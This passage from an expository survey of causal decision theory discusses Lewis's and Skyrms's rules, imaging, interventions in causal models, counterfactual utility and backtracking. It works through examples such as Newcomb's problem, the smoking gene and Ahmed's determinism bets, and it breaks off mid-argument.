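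Lewis's *Principal Principle* connects chances to credences. Roughly, someone who knows an event's chance, and has no special information about how it will turn out, should have a credence in it equal to that chance. So P(S|A & K) should equal the chance that S would have under hypothesis K if the agent did A.

Lewis still needs a weaker form of conditional excluded middle, which says that for each act and each world, there is one definite set of chances that would result. Gallow notes that Lewis accepted this "not without misgivings". Joyce doubts it. Suppose, for example, that you had one more child than you ever actually will. Joyce thinks the facts don't settle the chance that she would grow up to be a dentist. He requires only that the weight on a state be at least its expected chance, and at most one minus the expected chance that the state fails to hold. If someone is 60% confident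 that the chance of a state would be one half, and 40% confident that there would be no definite chance, her weight on that state can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts there are facts about what an act would lead to should also doubt that there are always facts about the chances. This seems right about the dentist but less convincing about the coin, since the coin's shape and the way people toss coins give it a chance of landing heads even if it stays in someone's pocket.

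Skyrms distrusted counterfactual conditionals because they are ambiguous, so he explained them in terms of chance. On his account, "if I did A, the chance of S would be x" is true when A and the factors outside the agent's influence together fix the chance of S at x. With that reading, he accepted Lewis's rule as well as Gibbard and Harper's.

### Agreement with the counterfactual rule

Lewis's rule gives the same scores as Stalnaker's when every state's chance would be either 0 or 1. In Gallow's reconstruction, each K then determines one state for each act, and "the chance of S would be 1" means the same as "S would hold". The proof also assumes that A & S settles everything the agent cares about, so adding K doesn't change the value of A & S.

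1. A □→ S is true under some K's and false under the rest. Its probability is the sum of P(K) over the K's that include it.
2. If K includes A □→ S, then S is certain given A & K, by modus ponens. If K doesn't include it, K includes A □→ S* for some other state S*, and S has probability zero given A & K. So P(A □→ S) = Σ P(K)P(S|A & K).
3. Put this into Stalnaker's rule and group the terms by K. The result is Σ P(K) × [Σ P(S|A & K)u(A & S)]. The square bracket is V(A & K), so this is Lewis's rule.

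Skyrms's K's may be more detailed than Lewis's, but Gallow proves that this need not affect the score. Suppose that each K together with an act fixes the chances, and that the agent's credences follow those chances. If she splits a K into pieces, the act leads to the same chances in each piece, so it has the same value in each. The credences in the pieces add up to P(K), so the act's score doesn't change. For example, the smoker could divide "gene" by the color of her neighbor's car without changing any score.

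### News from the future

Lewis's and Sobel's rules can differ when an agent's credences don't follow the chances. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, published parts of a correspondence with Lewis from 1982 that deals with such cases. In the version of Sobel's rule that Rabinowicz discusses, each possible world v has its own chances for what would happen if the agent did A. Writing T(w) for the chance at v that world w would then be actual, the rule is

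U(A) = Σ P(v) × [Σ T(w)u(w)]

The expression in square brackets is the utility of A at v. Sobel uses the chances directly in the formula, whereas Lewis uses the agent's credences given A & K.

In his letter, Lewis imagines someone who can spend all he has on armor before a battle. The armor would greatly improve his chance of surviving but leave him poor if he survived. He also has news from the future that he will survive, and excellent reasons to trust it, but he can't learn from it whether he will have bought the armor. Rabinowicz gives survival a value of 100 and poverty −10, and sets the chance of survival at 2/3 with the armor and 1/3 without it.

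With these chances, Sobel's rule gives about 57 for buying the armor and 33 for not buying it. Lewis's formula uses credences, and the man is certain he will survive whatever he does, so buying scores 90 and not buying scores 100. The evidential rule gives the same scores. But Lewis didn't intend his rule to apply to such cases. He wrote that he had no idea whether it was rational to buy the armor, because "there are excellent reasons both ways".

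Rabinowicz prefers to use *centered* chances, which take account of how chance events actually turn out. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. If the toss didn't depend on the bet, the centered chance that she would have won is 1, although the ordinary chance was one half. Similarly, if the man is in fact going to buy the armor and survive, the centered chance of his surviving with armor is 1, but without armor it is still 1/3. If he isn't going to buy it, the figures are 2/3 with armor and 1 without. Let p be his credence that he will buy it. The scores are

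- buying: 90p + 56.7(1 − p)
- not buying: 33.3p + 100(1 − p)

and buying wins if p is above 13/30, or about 0.43. He should buy the armor if he is confident enough that he is going to. Rabinowicz admits that this is strange, but thinks that these cases are strange anyway.

Centered chances rarely change the advice in ordinary cases, where an agent has no inside information about chance events. They are also hard to define. Rabinowicz suggests defining them as the values that ordinary chances approach over time. But if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the chance of at least one head is always 1, even if the coin happens never to land heads. Rabinowicz concedes he has no answer to this.

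### Choosing the wrong states

The evidential score is the same on every partition, but Lewis's formula gives the causal score only if the states are suitable. If the smoker puts other states in place of the K's, she gets different answers:

| States | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| A single state that is sure to hold | −4.6 | −2.4 |
| Gene, no gene | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Cancer, no cancer | −2 | −5 |

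If the only state is one that is sure to hold, its weight is 1 and combining it with the act doesn't change the act's value, so the formula gives the evidential scores. If the states are "cancer" and "no cancer", cancer gets a weight of 0.5 in both rows, and the scores leave out the harm done by smoking. Smoking would then score higher even if the pleasure were worth only 0.5, although it should score lower under both the causal and the evidential rule.

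The formula fails completely if each state fixes the agent's utility, because u(A & S) then depends only on S and every option gets the same score. Suppose a patient cares only about recovering, which is worth 1, and a drug would raise her chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.8. She is as likely to take it as not, so her credence in recovering is 0.55. With the states "recover" and "don't recover", taking the drug and refusing it both score 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55.

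To remedy this, Lewis restricts the states to dependency hypotheses. The drug influences whether the patient recovers, so "recover" doesn't qualify. Her states should be "recover either way", "recover only with the drug" and "don't recover either way". If these have credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the drug scores 0.8 and refusing it scores 0.3.

A dependency hypothesis must also be compatible with every act. Hedden worried that, because no act causes itself, a full account of what doesn't depend causally on the agent's act might include which act she does and so rule out the others. Gallow replies that Lewis's hypotheses describe only how other things depend on the act. Lewis also needs P(A & K) to be above zero, because V(A & K) is otherwise undefined. He thought a rational agent would never be certain enough to make this probability exactly zero, and wrote that "very, very small denominators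 do not make utilities go undefined".

Ellery Eells objected that choosing the right states requires a subtle grasp of causation. One way to avoid this requirement is to keep P(S) as the weight and change what the agent evaluates in each cell. Sobel's rule can be adapted for this purpose because it gives A a utility at every world, including worlds where the agent does something else. She can average those utilities over the worlds in any state S to get the value of A given S. Paul Weirich also uses this value in place of u(A & S).

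Suppose the patient isn't going to recover. Either the drug can't help her (probability 0.2), or it would have helped but she didn't take it (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Given that she isn't going to recover, taking the drug therefore has a value of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, whereas taking it and not recovering has a value of 0. Given that she is going to recover, taking it has a value of 1. The drug's score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.56 ≈ 0.8, which is correct even though the states are still "recover" and "don't recover".

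Armendt builds a theory on preferences of this kind and uses them to answer Eells. If K is a suitable state, an agent who supposes K should value A the same whether or not she also supposes that she does A. "The box is empty" passes this test in Newcomb's problem. Supposing that she takes both boxes normally makes taking both look worse, because the opaque box is then probably empty, but it makes no difference once she has supposed that the box is empty. "Don't recover" fails, because the drug's value falls from 0.56 to 0 when the patient also supposes that she takes it. An agent can therefore recognize suitable states from her own preferences. She doesn't need a theory of causation to apply the test, though she may still need causal beliefs, since her preferences will usually depend on them.

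Joyce changes both the weight of each state and the value of the act in that state. The weight is the state's causal probability, meaning how likely the state would be if the agent did the act. The value is an average over whatever the state leaves open, also weighted by causal probabilities. Gallow shows that this rule gives an act the same score on every partition, by much the same proof as for Jeffrey's rule. In the smoking case, cancer has a causal probability of 0.55 if the agent smokes and 0.45 if she doesn't. With "cancer" and "no cancer" as the states, smoking scores 0.55 × (−7) + 0.45 × 3 = −2.5 and not smoking scores 0.45 × (−10) + 0.55 × 0 = −4.5. These are the same scores as when the states are whether she has the gene. Joyce obtains causal probabilities by imaging, and an intervention on smoking in a causal model would give the same 0.55 and 0.45.

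## Scoring by imaging and by intervention

Lewis described imaging in the 1976 paper where he proved that no conditional's probability can always match a conditional probability. Imaging on an agent's doing A moves all the probability of each possible world where she does something else to the nearest world where she does A. Conditioning, which gives the evidential weights, instead pools the probability of those other worlds and divides it among the worlds where she does A, in proportion to the probability they already have.

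### Where the probability goes

Suppose the agent in front of Newcomb's boxes is 90% sure that she will take both, and thinks the predictor is 95% reliable whichever she does. Four worlds cover everything she cares about:

| World | Credence now | After conditioning on one box | After imaging on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
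| Both boxes, million | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

To score taking one box, both methods reassign the 0.9 of her credence in the bottom two rows. Conditioning splits it 95 to 5, the ratio already in the top two rows, so 0.855 goes to the world with the million and 0.045 to the world with the empty box. Imaging keeps the contents of the box fixed, so 0.045 goes to the world with the million and 0.855 to the world with the empty box. Taking one box scores 950,000 after conditioning and 140,000 after imaging. Taking both boxes scores 141,000 after imaging.

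Sobel and Joyce use imaging to define the causal score. If P_A(w) is the probability of world w after imaging on A, and v(w) is its utility, then

U(A) = Σ P_A(w)v(w)

This is Jeffrey's average over worlds with P_A(w) in place of P(w|A).

Moving all of a world's probability to one nearest world raises the problem of the untossed coin. Peter Gärdenfors therefore generalized imaging in 1982 so that a world's probability can be split among several worlds, for example half to a world where the coin lands heads and half to one where it lands tails. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, points out that Lewis's and Skyrms's rule is a form of this generalized imaging. The rule moves each world's probability to the A-worlds that share its dependency hypothesis K, in proportion to the agent's credence in them.

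Imaging yields no recommendation until we specify which worlds are nearest to which. If the nearest worlds were always ones where the predictor is right, imaging on one-boxing would make the million certain. A causal decision theorist therefore needs a constraint: if S is causally independent of A, imaging on A must leave the credence in S unchanged, so that P_A(S) = P(S). This holds if imaging on A never moves probability between worlds where S is true and worlds where it is false. In the table, the credence in the million is 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14 before imaging and still 0.14 afterwards. Imaging itself only redistributes probability, so the theory's causal content comes from the constraint. As Schwarz says, one still has to explain why worlds with an empty box should be nearest to other worlds with an empty box.

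### Representation theorems

Few people could say offhand what their credences and utilities are. Decision theorists therefore try to prove *representation theorems*, which show that anyone whose attitudes meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing an expected score. Ethan Bolker proved one for Jeffrey's theory, and Joyce considered the lack of an adequate counterpart the main foundational weakness of causal decision theory.

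His own theorem starts from two kinds of comparison. The agent can judge that X is more likely supposing C than Y is supposing D, and she can make similar judgments about which would be more desirable. The things she can suppose include all her acts. Leaving out some technical conditions, Joyce requires that

- whatever she supposes is certain under that supposition, and supposing something she is already certain of changes nothing;
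- her beliefs and preferences under any single supposition obey the axioms of Bolker's theorem;
- her comparisons across suppositions are complete and transitive;
- supposing something doesn't change how much she values a fully specified outcome;
- her preferences across suppositions fit her judgments of likelihood.

If she meets these conditions, exactly one function gives the probability of each X on each supposition. A matching value function also exists, and it is unique except for its zero and unit.

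The proof first gives each supposition its own scale of value. These scales can have different units and zero points, so Joyce aligns them by finding prospects that the agent ranks as equally good under different suppositions. Suppose two prospects have values of 11 and 5 on the scale for "I study", and the prospects ranked equal to them have values of 5 and 2 on the scale for "I go out". Doubling the numbers on the second scale and adding 1 makes the two scales agree.

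These conditions don't determine what kind of supposing the agent is doing. An evidential decision theorist can add a condition that makes the probabilities conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist can add one that ties the probabilities to what the act would bring about. If conditional excluded middle holds, for example, she can require that X is at least as likely supposing C as Y is supposing D exactly when C □→ X is at least as likely as D □→ Y. Joyce concludes that the two theories agree about what value is but disagree about which beliefs an agent should use to evaluate her acts. The theorem removes an advantage of evidential decision theory, but it can't settle the dispute, because agents of both kinds satisfy its axioms.

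Armendt had earlier derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, using Peter Fishburn's theorem about preferences among acts on various hypotheses. Joyce objects that he can't see where causation enters into Armendt's test for suitable states. He also objects that Fishburn's theorem requires, for any two events, an act that the agent would prefer to do given the first rather than the second, even if the first is far worse. Joyce says there is no such act when the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace.

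Joyce's theorem doesn't need such acts, but it takes judgments of likelihood as given. Armendt's theorem is therefore more promising for anyone who wants to define belief in terms of preference. Joyce considers this aim misguided because he thinks the laws of rational belief don't reduce to laws of rational desire.

### Replacing an equation

Neither theorem helps an agent work out what her act would cause. For that she can use a causal model, which has an equation for each variable showing how its value depends on its direct causes. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the smoking case in this way. For the smoker whose cigarettes do her some harm, the equations could be

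- gene := 1 if e₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- smoke := 1 if e₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 × gene, otherwise 0
- cancer := 1 if e₃ < 0.1 + 0.7 × gene + 0.1 × smoke, otherwise 0
- utility := 3 × smoke − 10 × cancer

The e's are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for every influence the model leaves out. The sign := means that the causes are on the right and the effect is on the left. These equations reproduce the smoker's earlier credences if 80% of people with the gene and 20% of people without it smoke.

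To find out what smoking would do, one deletes the equation for "smoke" and writes 1 wherever that variable occurs in the other equations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls this a "mini-surgery" on the model and writes it as do(smoke = 1). The gene keeps its probability of 0.5, so the risk of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Setting the variable to 0 gives a risk of 0.45, so each act gets the same score as under Lewis's rule.

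Conditioning on smoking leaves all four equations in place and selects the cases where the second gives 1. Since 80% of those cases have the gene, the risk is 0.76, as in the evidential score. Sjölander defines the evidential rule as maximizing E(U|A = a) and the causal rule as maximizing E(U(a)), where E is an average and U(a) is the utility the agent would get if an intervention set her act to a. Sjölander then compares the rules by how well whole populations would do under them.

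### Working from probabilities alone

People rarely know the equations. For simple acts, Pearl shows that the graph and the ordinary probabilities are enough. Let z range over the possible values of the variables that the act doesn't affect. Then

P(y|do(a)) = Σ P(y|a & z)P(z)

This is the *adjustment formula*. In the smoking case, z is whether the agent has the gene, and the formula gives 0.55 again. Lewis's rule uses the same weights P(z), with each value of z as a dependency hypothesis.

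The formula is correct only if z includes every common cause of the act and the outcome. If the smoker has never heard of the gene and has nothing to put in its place, the formula reduces to P(cancer|smoke) = 0.76, and she would then mistake the evidential score for the causal one. Sjölander proposes adding all the common causes to the model as separate variables, which the smoker can do only if she knows or suspects what they are. z must also exclude effects of the act, for the same reason that "cancer" and "no cancer" were unsuitable states for Lewis's rule.

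Every act must also have a nonzero probability for every value of z. If everybody with the gene smoked, P(cancer|don't smoke & gene) would be 0/0. The equation for cancer would still give a risk of 0.8 for someone with the gene who doesn't smoke, but this risk could not be calculated from the probabilities alone.

### Deciding as an interventionist

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that causal decision theorists should treat choices as interventions, and Christopher Hitchcock later defended a similar view. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, builds the idea into Lewis's rule:

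U(a) = Σ P(K)V(do(A = a), K)

Each K is now a causal hypothesis, made up of a graph and a set of chances that satisfies the *causal Markov condition* for that graph. Under this condition, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything except its own effects, given its direct causes. K can be much simpler than Lewis's complete account of what depends on what, because it needs only the variables that matter to the decision and their common causes.

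An agent who is unsure of the graph weights each graph by her credence in it. Suppose the smoker knows only that 76% of smokers and 24% of non-smokers get cancer. One hypothesis is the model with the gene, in which smoking adds 0.10 to the risk. The other is that there is no such gene and smoking is responsible for the whole difference of 0.52. The scores are

| | Gene and slight harm | Smoking does all the harm |
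|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| Don't smoke | −4.5 | −2.4 |

If q is her credence in the second hypothesis, smoking scores 2(1 − q) − 2.2q higher than quitting, so she should quit if q is above about 0.48. More data on how many smokers get cancer wouldn't help her, since both hypotheses fit the data equally well. She would need evidence about the gene, or an experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke or not.

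Stern also describes a case where the evidential rule is the less cautious one. Smoking causes cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them from it, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose that half of people have the gene, that 80% of them and 20% of the others smoke, and that smoking adds 0.3 to the risk of cancer while the gene subtracts 0.5. If the risk for non-smokers without the gene is 0.6, then half of smokers and half of non-smokers get cancer. A person who values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10 will smoke if she follows the evidential rule. But an intervention to make her smoke would raise her risk from 0.35 to 0.65, an expected loss of 3 against a gain of 1 from smoking, so the interventionist rule favors not smoking.

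Choices may not really be interventions. Stern represents the decision to smoke as an extra cause of smoking that shares no causes with the gene. By the Markov condition, the decision is then no evidence about the gene, even though smoking is. This is hard to believe in Newcomb's problem, because if the agent's decision and the prediction had no common cause, and neither caused the other, the two would be independent and she would have no reason to think the predictor any good. Interventionists do better to treat do(A) as a way of supposing an act, whatever its real causes are. Gallow describes it this way, as a stipulation to hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes to intervene on the agent's decision procedure instead, notes that any formal version of the causal rule will favor taking both boxes as long as it makes the prediction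 causally independent of the act.

### Where imaging and intervention agree

Pearl proved that do(A = a) is a form of imaging if worlds with the same past are equally near and each world's probability is divided among the nearest worlds where A = a in proportion to the credence they already have. In the smoking case, the agent has credence 0.4 that she smokes and has the gene, and 0.1 that she has the gene but doesn't smoke. Imaging on smoking moves that 0.1 to worlds where she smokes and has the gene. Nine tenths of it goes to worlds where she also gets cancer, which raises their total probability from 0.36 to 0.45. Among worlds without the gene, imaging raises the probability that she smokes and gets cancer from 0.02 to 0.10. The total probability of cancer is then 0.55, as before.

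The proof works for any act that sets a variable to a particular value. "Exercise for at least half an hour a day" doesn't do this, because there are many ways to carry it out. In Pearl's example, some people have a terrible dinner and wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. One driver in ten is paid by the third restaurant to take everybody there. The rest take eight customers in nine to the first restaurant and one in nine to the second. Overall, the second and third restaurants each get 10% of customers, so conditioning on "not the first" makes them equally likely. Imaging within each type of driver gives the second restaurant 0.9 and the third 0.1. An intervention on "the second or the third" is undefined.

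A defender of imaging can count this as a gap in the interventionist's theory. Pearl thinks the gap is a useful warning. Imaging fills it by assuming that drivers barred from the first restaurant will keep the same relative preference between the other two, and nothing in the model supports this. The warning seems right for decision theory. An agent who doesn't know how she would carry out an option needs to either describe it more finely or form a view about what she would do.

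The methods also differ when one conditional is inside another. Suppose two executioners shoot if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is fatal. The captain has signaled, both have fired, and the prisoner is dead. Intervention makes this sentence true: "if the first executioner fired, then if the captain hadn't signaled, the prisoner would have died". Intervening to make the executioner fire makes his shot independent of the captain's signal, so he fires even without one. Since he did fire, modus ponens implies that the prisoner would have died without the signal, which is false because nobody would have fired. Stern credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with showing that modus ponens can fail in this way. It can't fail this way under Stalnaker's account, because the nearest world where the executioner fires is the actual one, with all its causal connections intact.

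This rarely matters for scoring an act. Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable unchanged, so only someone who cares about such conditionals for their own sake could get a different score.

### Caring about what other acts would have done

Some people care about what would have happened otherwise. A physician may think it worse to give a new drug that kills a patient who would have survived on the standard treatment than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, represent this with a utility u(d; y₀, y₁), where d is the treatment given, y₀ is the outcome the patient would have on the standard treatment and y₁ is the outcome the patient would have on the new drug. Each treatment's score is the average of this utility, weighted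 by the joint probabilities of y₀ and y₁.

Those joint probabilities are hard to get. Suppose 60% of patients would survive with the new drug and 50% without it. The drug might save 10% and kill nobody, or it might save 50% and kill 40%. If each patient killed counts twice as much as each patient saved, the drug is worth 10 per hundred patients in the first case and 50 − 80 = −30 in the second. A randomized trial can't distinguish the cases, because each patient gets only one treatment. The interventions do(drug) and do(standard) can't distinguish them either, because each gives only its own survival rate. Structural equations can determine the joint probabilities. In the smoker's model, e₃ has the same value whether or not she smokes, so smoking gives cancer to one person in ten who would otherwise have avoided it and protects nobody. But other equations with the same graph and probabilities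 would give different numbers.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that utilities of this kind lead to nonsense. In their example, someone playing Russian roulette must choose between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. Her utility is 1 if she picks the dangerous game and survives when the safer one would have killed her, 0.5 if she picks the safer game and survives when the dangerous one would have killed her, and 0 otherwise. If the two outcomes are independent, the dangerous game scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the safer one scores 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so by these utilities she should choose the dangerous one. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge setting bail. Cash bail might prevent some arrestees from committing new crimes and cause others to commit them, and a judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm done by the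 state.

They also answer the charge that such preferences violate John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility. The violations arise if one describes each option only by the chances of its actual results. If the description also includes what the other options would have produced, the preferences satisfy all the axioms.

Koch and colleagues apply this to a well-known experiment in which most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility for money alone can explain both choices, because the first requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u(4,000) and the second requires it to be less. A utility that includes regret at having missed a better result can explain both if the lotteries are independent.

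This defense shows that such preferences are consistent, but it makes the axioms easier to satisfy, because two options with the same chances of the same results no longer have to be equally good. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Gelman wrote that he doesn't see the appeal of these utilities and has never thought the decision-theoretic notion of regret makes sense.

An agent doesn't need joint probabilities if her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. Koch and colleagues show that her utility has this form exactly when she satisfies the standard axioms and is indifferent to how the potential outcomes are correlated. But when there are only two acts, such a utility always ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility that doesn't depend on what the other act would have done. So the physician's special concern about killing patients can make a difference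 to her choice between two treatments only if she has credences about how many patients the drug would save and how many it would kill.

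## Which counterfactuals to use

The question "What would happen if I did this?" can have more than one true answer. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, takes an example from Jackson. A woman is standing on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. Her friend says that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net and she would survive. Gallow thinks that neither is saying anything false. The friend holds fixed that there is no net and works out what a jump would lead to, while the woman holds fixed her wish to live and works out what must have led up to a jump. Her reading of the conditional is *backtracking* because it changes the past to fit the act.

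Gibbard and Harper's rule weights outcomes by credences in counterfactuals, so its advice depends on which reading the agent uses. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong has forecast that someone will take both of Newcomb's boxes, and she has just walked away with $1,000. Gallow notes that many people can hear both of these as true:

- If you had taken one box, he would have predicted that, and you would have got the million.
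- If you had taken one box, he would still have predicted both, and you would have got nothing.

On the backtracking reading, the rule favors taking one box, as in Dorst's argument about nearby worlds. If the agent's credences in the backtracking conditionals match the predictor's reliability, each act gets the same score that evidential decision theory gives it. A causal decision theorist therefore needs a reason to exclude this reading.

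### The case for holding the past fixed

Even if it is true that there would be a net if the woman on the roof stepped off, that is a terrible reason for her to do so. The net would be there only if something had already been different, and stepping off would not put it there.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow makes the point with a choice in which neither act dominates. An agent may take the box on the left or the box on the right. Both contain $100 if someone predicted yesterday that she would take the left one, and $10 if he predicted she would take the right. She is certain that the prediction is accurate. With backtracking conditionals, taking the left box scores 100 and taking the right scores 10, so she should be willing to pay up to $90 to take the left one. But a friend who could see inside would see the same amount in each box and think she was wasting her money. Gallow argues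 that she can control what she will have reason to believe about the boxes, and mistakes this for control over what is in them.

Defenders of backtracking can reply that people who take the left box go home with $100 and people who take the right one go home with $10. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that causal decision theorists have no non-circular answer to this. They say that people who break their rule would have done better by choosing differently, but that claim relies on their own preferred reading of the counterfactual. Price and Liu agree in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (2018) that the defence is circular. The friend who can see into the boxes makes the causal side more attractive, but the defence is still circular, since someone who backtracks can say that the agent has to choose without the friend's information.

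The counterfactuals should hold fixed whatever the act doesn't influence, which is usually the past but not always. In another of Gallow's cases, two gifts lie under a tree, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a sticker that makes no difference to who opens which gift, and an oracle who can perceive the future tells her that the gift she is going to put it on contains the toy. If she holds the oracle's words fixed, putting the sticker on her own gift looks like a way to get the toy. But she is helping to cause those words, because the oracle is reporting what she will do. Gallow holds the contents of the gifts fixed and lets the oracle's words vary, and then it doesn't matter where the sticker goes.

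Ordinary speakers seem to follow this rule for some future events. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adapts an example of Dorothy Edgington's in which someone declines to buy ticket 17 just before a lottery draw, and 17 wins. It seems true that she would have won if she had bought it, which assumes that 17 would still have come up. But it seems false that 17 would still have come up if the lottery company had used another, identical machine. This is because the choice of machine is part of what caused the result, whereas buying a ticket isn't.

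### Hedden and Gallow on the theory's name

If the agent should ask what would happen, "causal" may seem an odd name for the theory. Hedden (2023) argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that the counterfactual theory is a rival to causal decision theory, and a better one, because causation and counterfactual dependence do not coincide in three kinds of cases.

In cases of *overdetermination*, an act causes a good outcome that would have happened anyway. For example, someone could throw a rock and break a window that another rock was about to break. If she only wants the window broken, she has no reason to throw, even though her throw would cause it to break.

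In cases of *constitution*, an act amounts to a good outcome without causing it. Schwarz imagines Frank, who cares about speaking the truth for its own sake. When Frank makes a true statement, making it is speaking the truth, not a cause of speaking the truth. A rule that counted only the effects of his words would leave out something he cares about.

Hedden's remaining cases involve determinism. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then if the agent had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different, even though she cannot cause either to be different. Hedden thinks the counterfactual theory gives the right verdict in all three kinds of cases, and for the right reasons.

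Gallow answers that Hedden's theory is causal decision theory. He points out that every founder of the theory either stated it in counterfactuals or, like Skyrms, accepted a version that used them. The word "causal" refers to influence, as in "whether we catch the bus affects when we arrive", not to one event causing another. He admits that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote carelessly about the good results an act would cause, but says philosophers had not yet drawn the distinction clearly. Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce also had a tactical reason for the name, since they wanted to include people who analyzed influence differently.

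Gallow seems right about the history. If so, the overdetermination cases show only that some slogans about causal decision theory are inaccurate. One can deal with constitution by understanding causation broadly, as Kment does when he includes the relation between a fact and whatever makes it hold. Determinism is harder to deal with. Hedden accepts that, under determinism, something counterfactually depends on the agent's choice without being under her causal influence, and Gallow denies that this can happen.

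### Might the agent influence the prediction after all?

So far both sides have assumed that taking one box does not cause the predictor to have put the million in the box. Price and Liu question this assumption. If it were false, causal decision theory would recommend taking one box too.

Price and Liu start from a 1954 example of Michael Dummett's. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying "Click!" so that the letter would not be a bill. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem, since staying silent saves the money whatever is in the envelope. Dummett called the relation between the word and the contents "quasi-causation" in 1954 and backward causation ten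 years later.

A causal decision theorist will want to say that there is no causation here. Price and Liu think this leaves her with a dilemma:

- She can appeal to a test for causation that has nothing to do with rational choice, such as the principle that causes never come after their effects. She must then explain why rational agents should always respect that test, even in a case like Dummett's.
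- She can say that A causes B just when it would be rational to do A in order to get B. But then she can't use causal facts to decide whether saying "Click!" is rational, because she must settle that question before she knows the causal facts.

Price and Liu borrow the challenge from Lewis's work on chance. Lewis complained that other philosophers called something "chance" without showing why knowing about it should constrain anyone's beliefs, and Price and Liu make the same complaint about causation and action.

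Price and Liu say this argument doesn't justify giving up harmless cigarettes to avoid a cancer gene. People who quit for that reason carry the gene as often as others who would have liked to smoke, so they get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure of smoking. By contrast, people who take one box to get the million usually do get it.

Dummett required that the correlation have no ordinary causal explanation, and Newcomb's problem usually comes with one, since the predictor has studied the agent. But an ordinary explanation settles the smoker's case only because it implies that her strategy doesn't work. Price and Liu can say that one-boxing works whatever explains the predictor's success. A causal decision theorist will answer that it works only in the sense that one-boxers end up rich, and that each of them would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both boxes. The two sides are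 then arguing again about which counterfactuals to use.

An agent doesn't need to be convinced by Price and Liu for their argument to affect what she should do. Suppose her credence is c that taking one box would bring about the million and taking both would prevent it, and 1 − c that she has no influence over the contents. By Lewis's rule, the score for one box minus the score for both is

999,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c − 1,000

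which is positive if c is above 0.001. A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box unless she is more than 99.9% sure that the causal facts are the standard ones. Price and Liu would not put it this way, since they think the dispute is partly about what "cause" means, but two-boxers need to be very confident about that as well.

### Deterministic laws

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the universe at any time, together with the laws, fixes everything else that happens. If an agent keeps her arm down, the laws and yesterday's state of the universe guaranteed that she would. So in every possible world where she raises it, either yesterday was different or something breaks our laws.

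On Lewis's account, the nearest world where she raises her arm matches ours until shortly before she does so, when a small "miracle" (an event that our laws rule out) starts the arm moving. On Cian Dorr's (2016) account, the nearest world obeys our laws throughout but differs from ours at every earlier time, though perhaps only slightly. It is strange to think that the laws of physics would have been false if someone had raised her arm, and no less strange to think that the early universe would have been different.

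Arif Ahmed showed that these accounts also lead to bad advice. He asks us to imagine an agent who is certain of determinism and must choose between two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the universe and the actual laws determine that she will take Bet 2:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

Nothing she does now can change the past or the laws, so on Lewis's account P has the same probability p whichever bet she supposes she takes. Bet 1 scores 11p − 1 and Bet 2 scores 11p − 10. Bet 1 dominates because it is better by 9 whether or not P is true. But Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that she isn't taking that very bet. She loses 1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false, and wins 1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is then true. She cannot win or lose 10.

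The table looks like the one for Newcomb's problem, and the dominance argument is the same. But a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can hope to be one of the rare people the predictor got wrong, while nobody has ever won 10 from Bet 1 or could without breaking the laws.

Dorr's account gives the right answer here, since it lets the past vary with the bet. Kment therefore changes the proposition to the claim that the laws, together with the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday, determine that she takes Bet 2. On Dorr's account, the laws would be the same whichever bet she took, and the new proposition refers to the same past state either way. So it is independent of her choice, and the rule favors Bet 1 again.

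### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other, simpler case, an agent is 90% confident that L, a deterministic theory, is true. She can assert L or deny it, and she gets 1 for saying something true and 0 for saying something false. She should surely assert L.

Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will assert L, whether or not it is true. On Lewis's account there are three possibilities:

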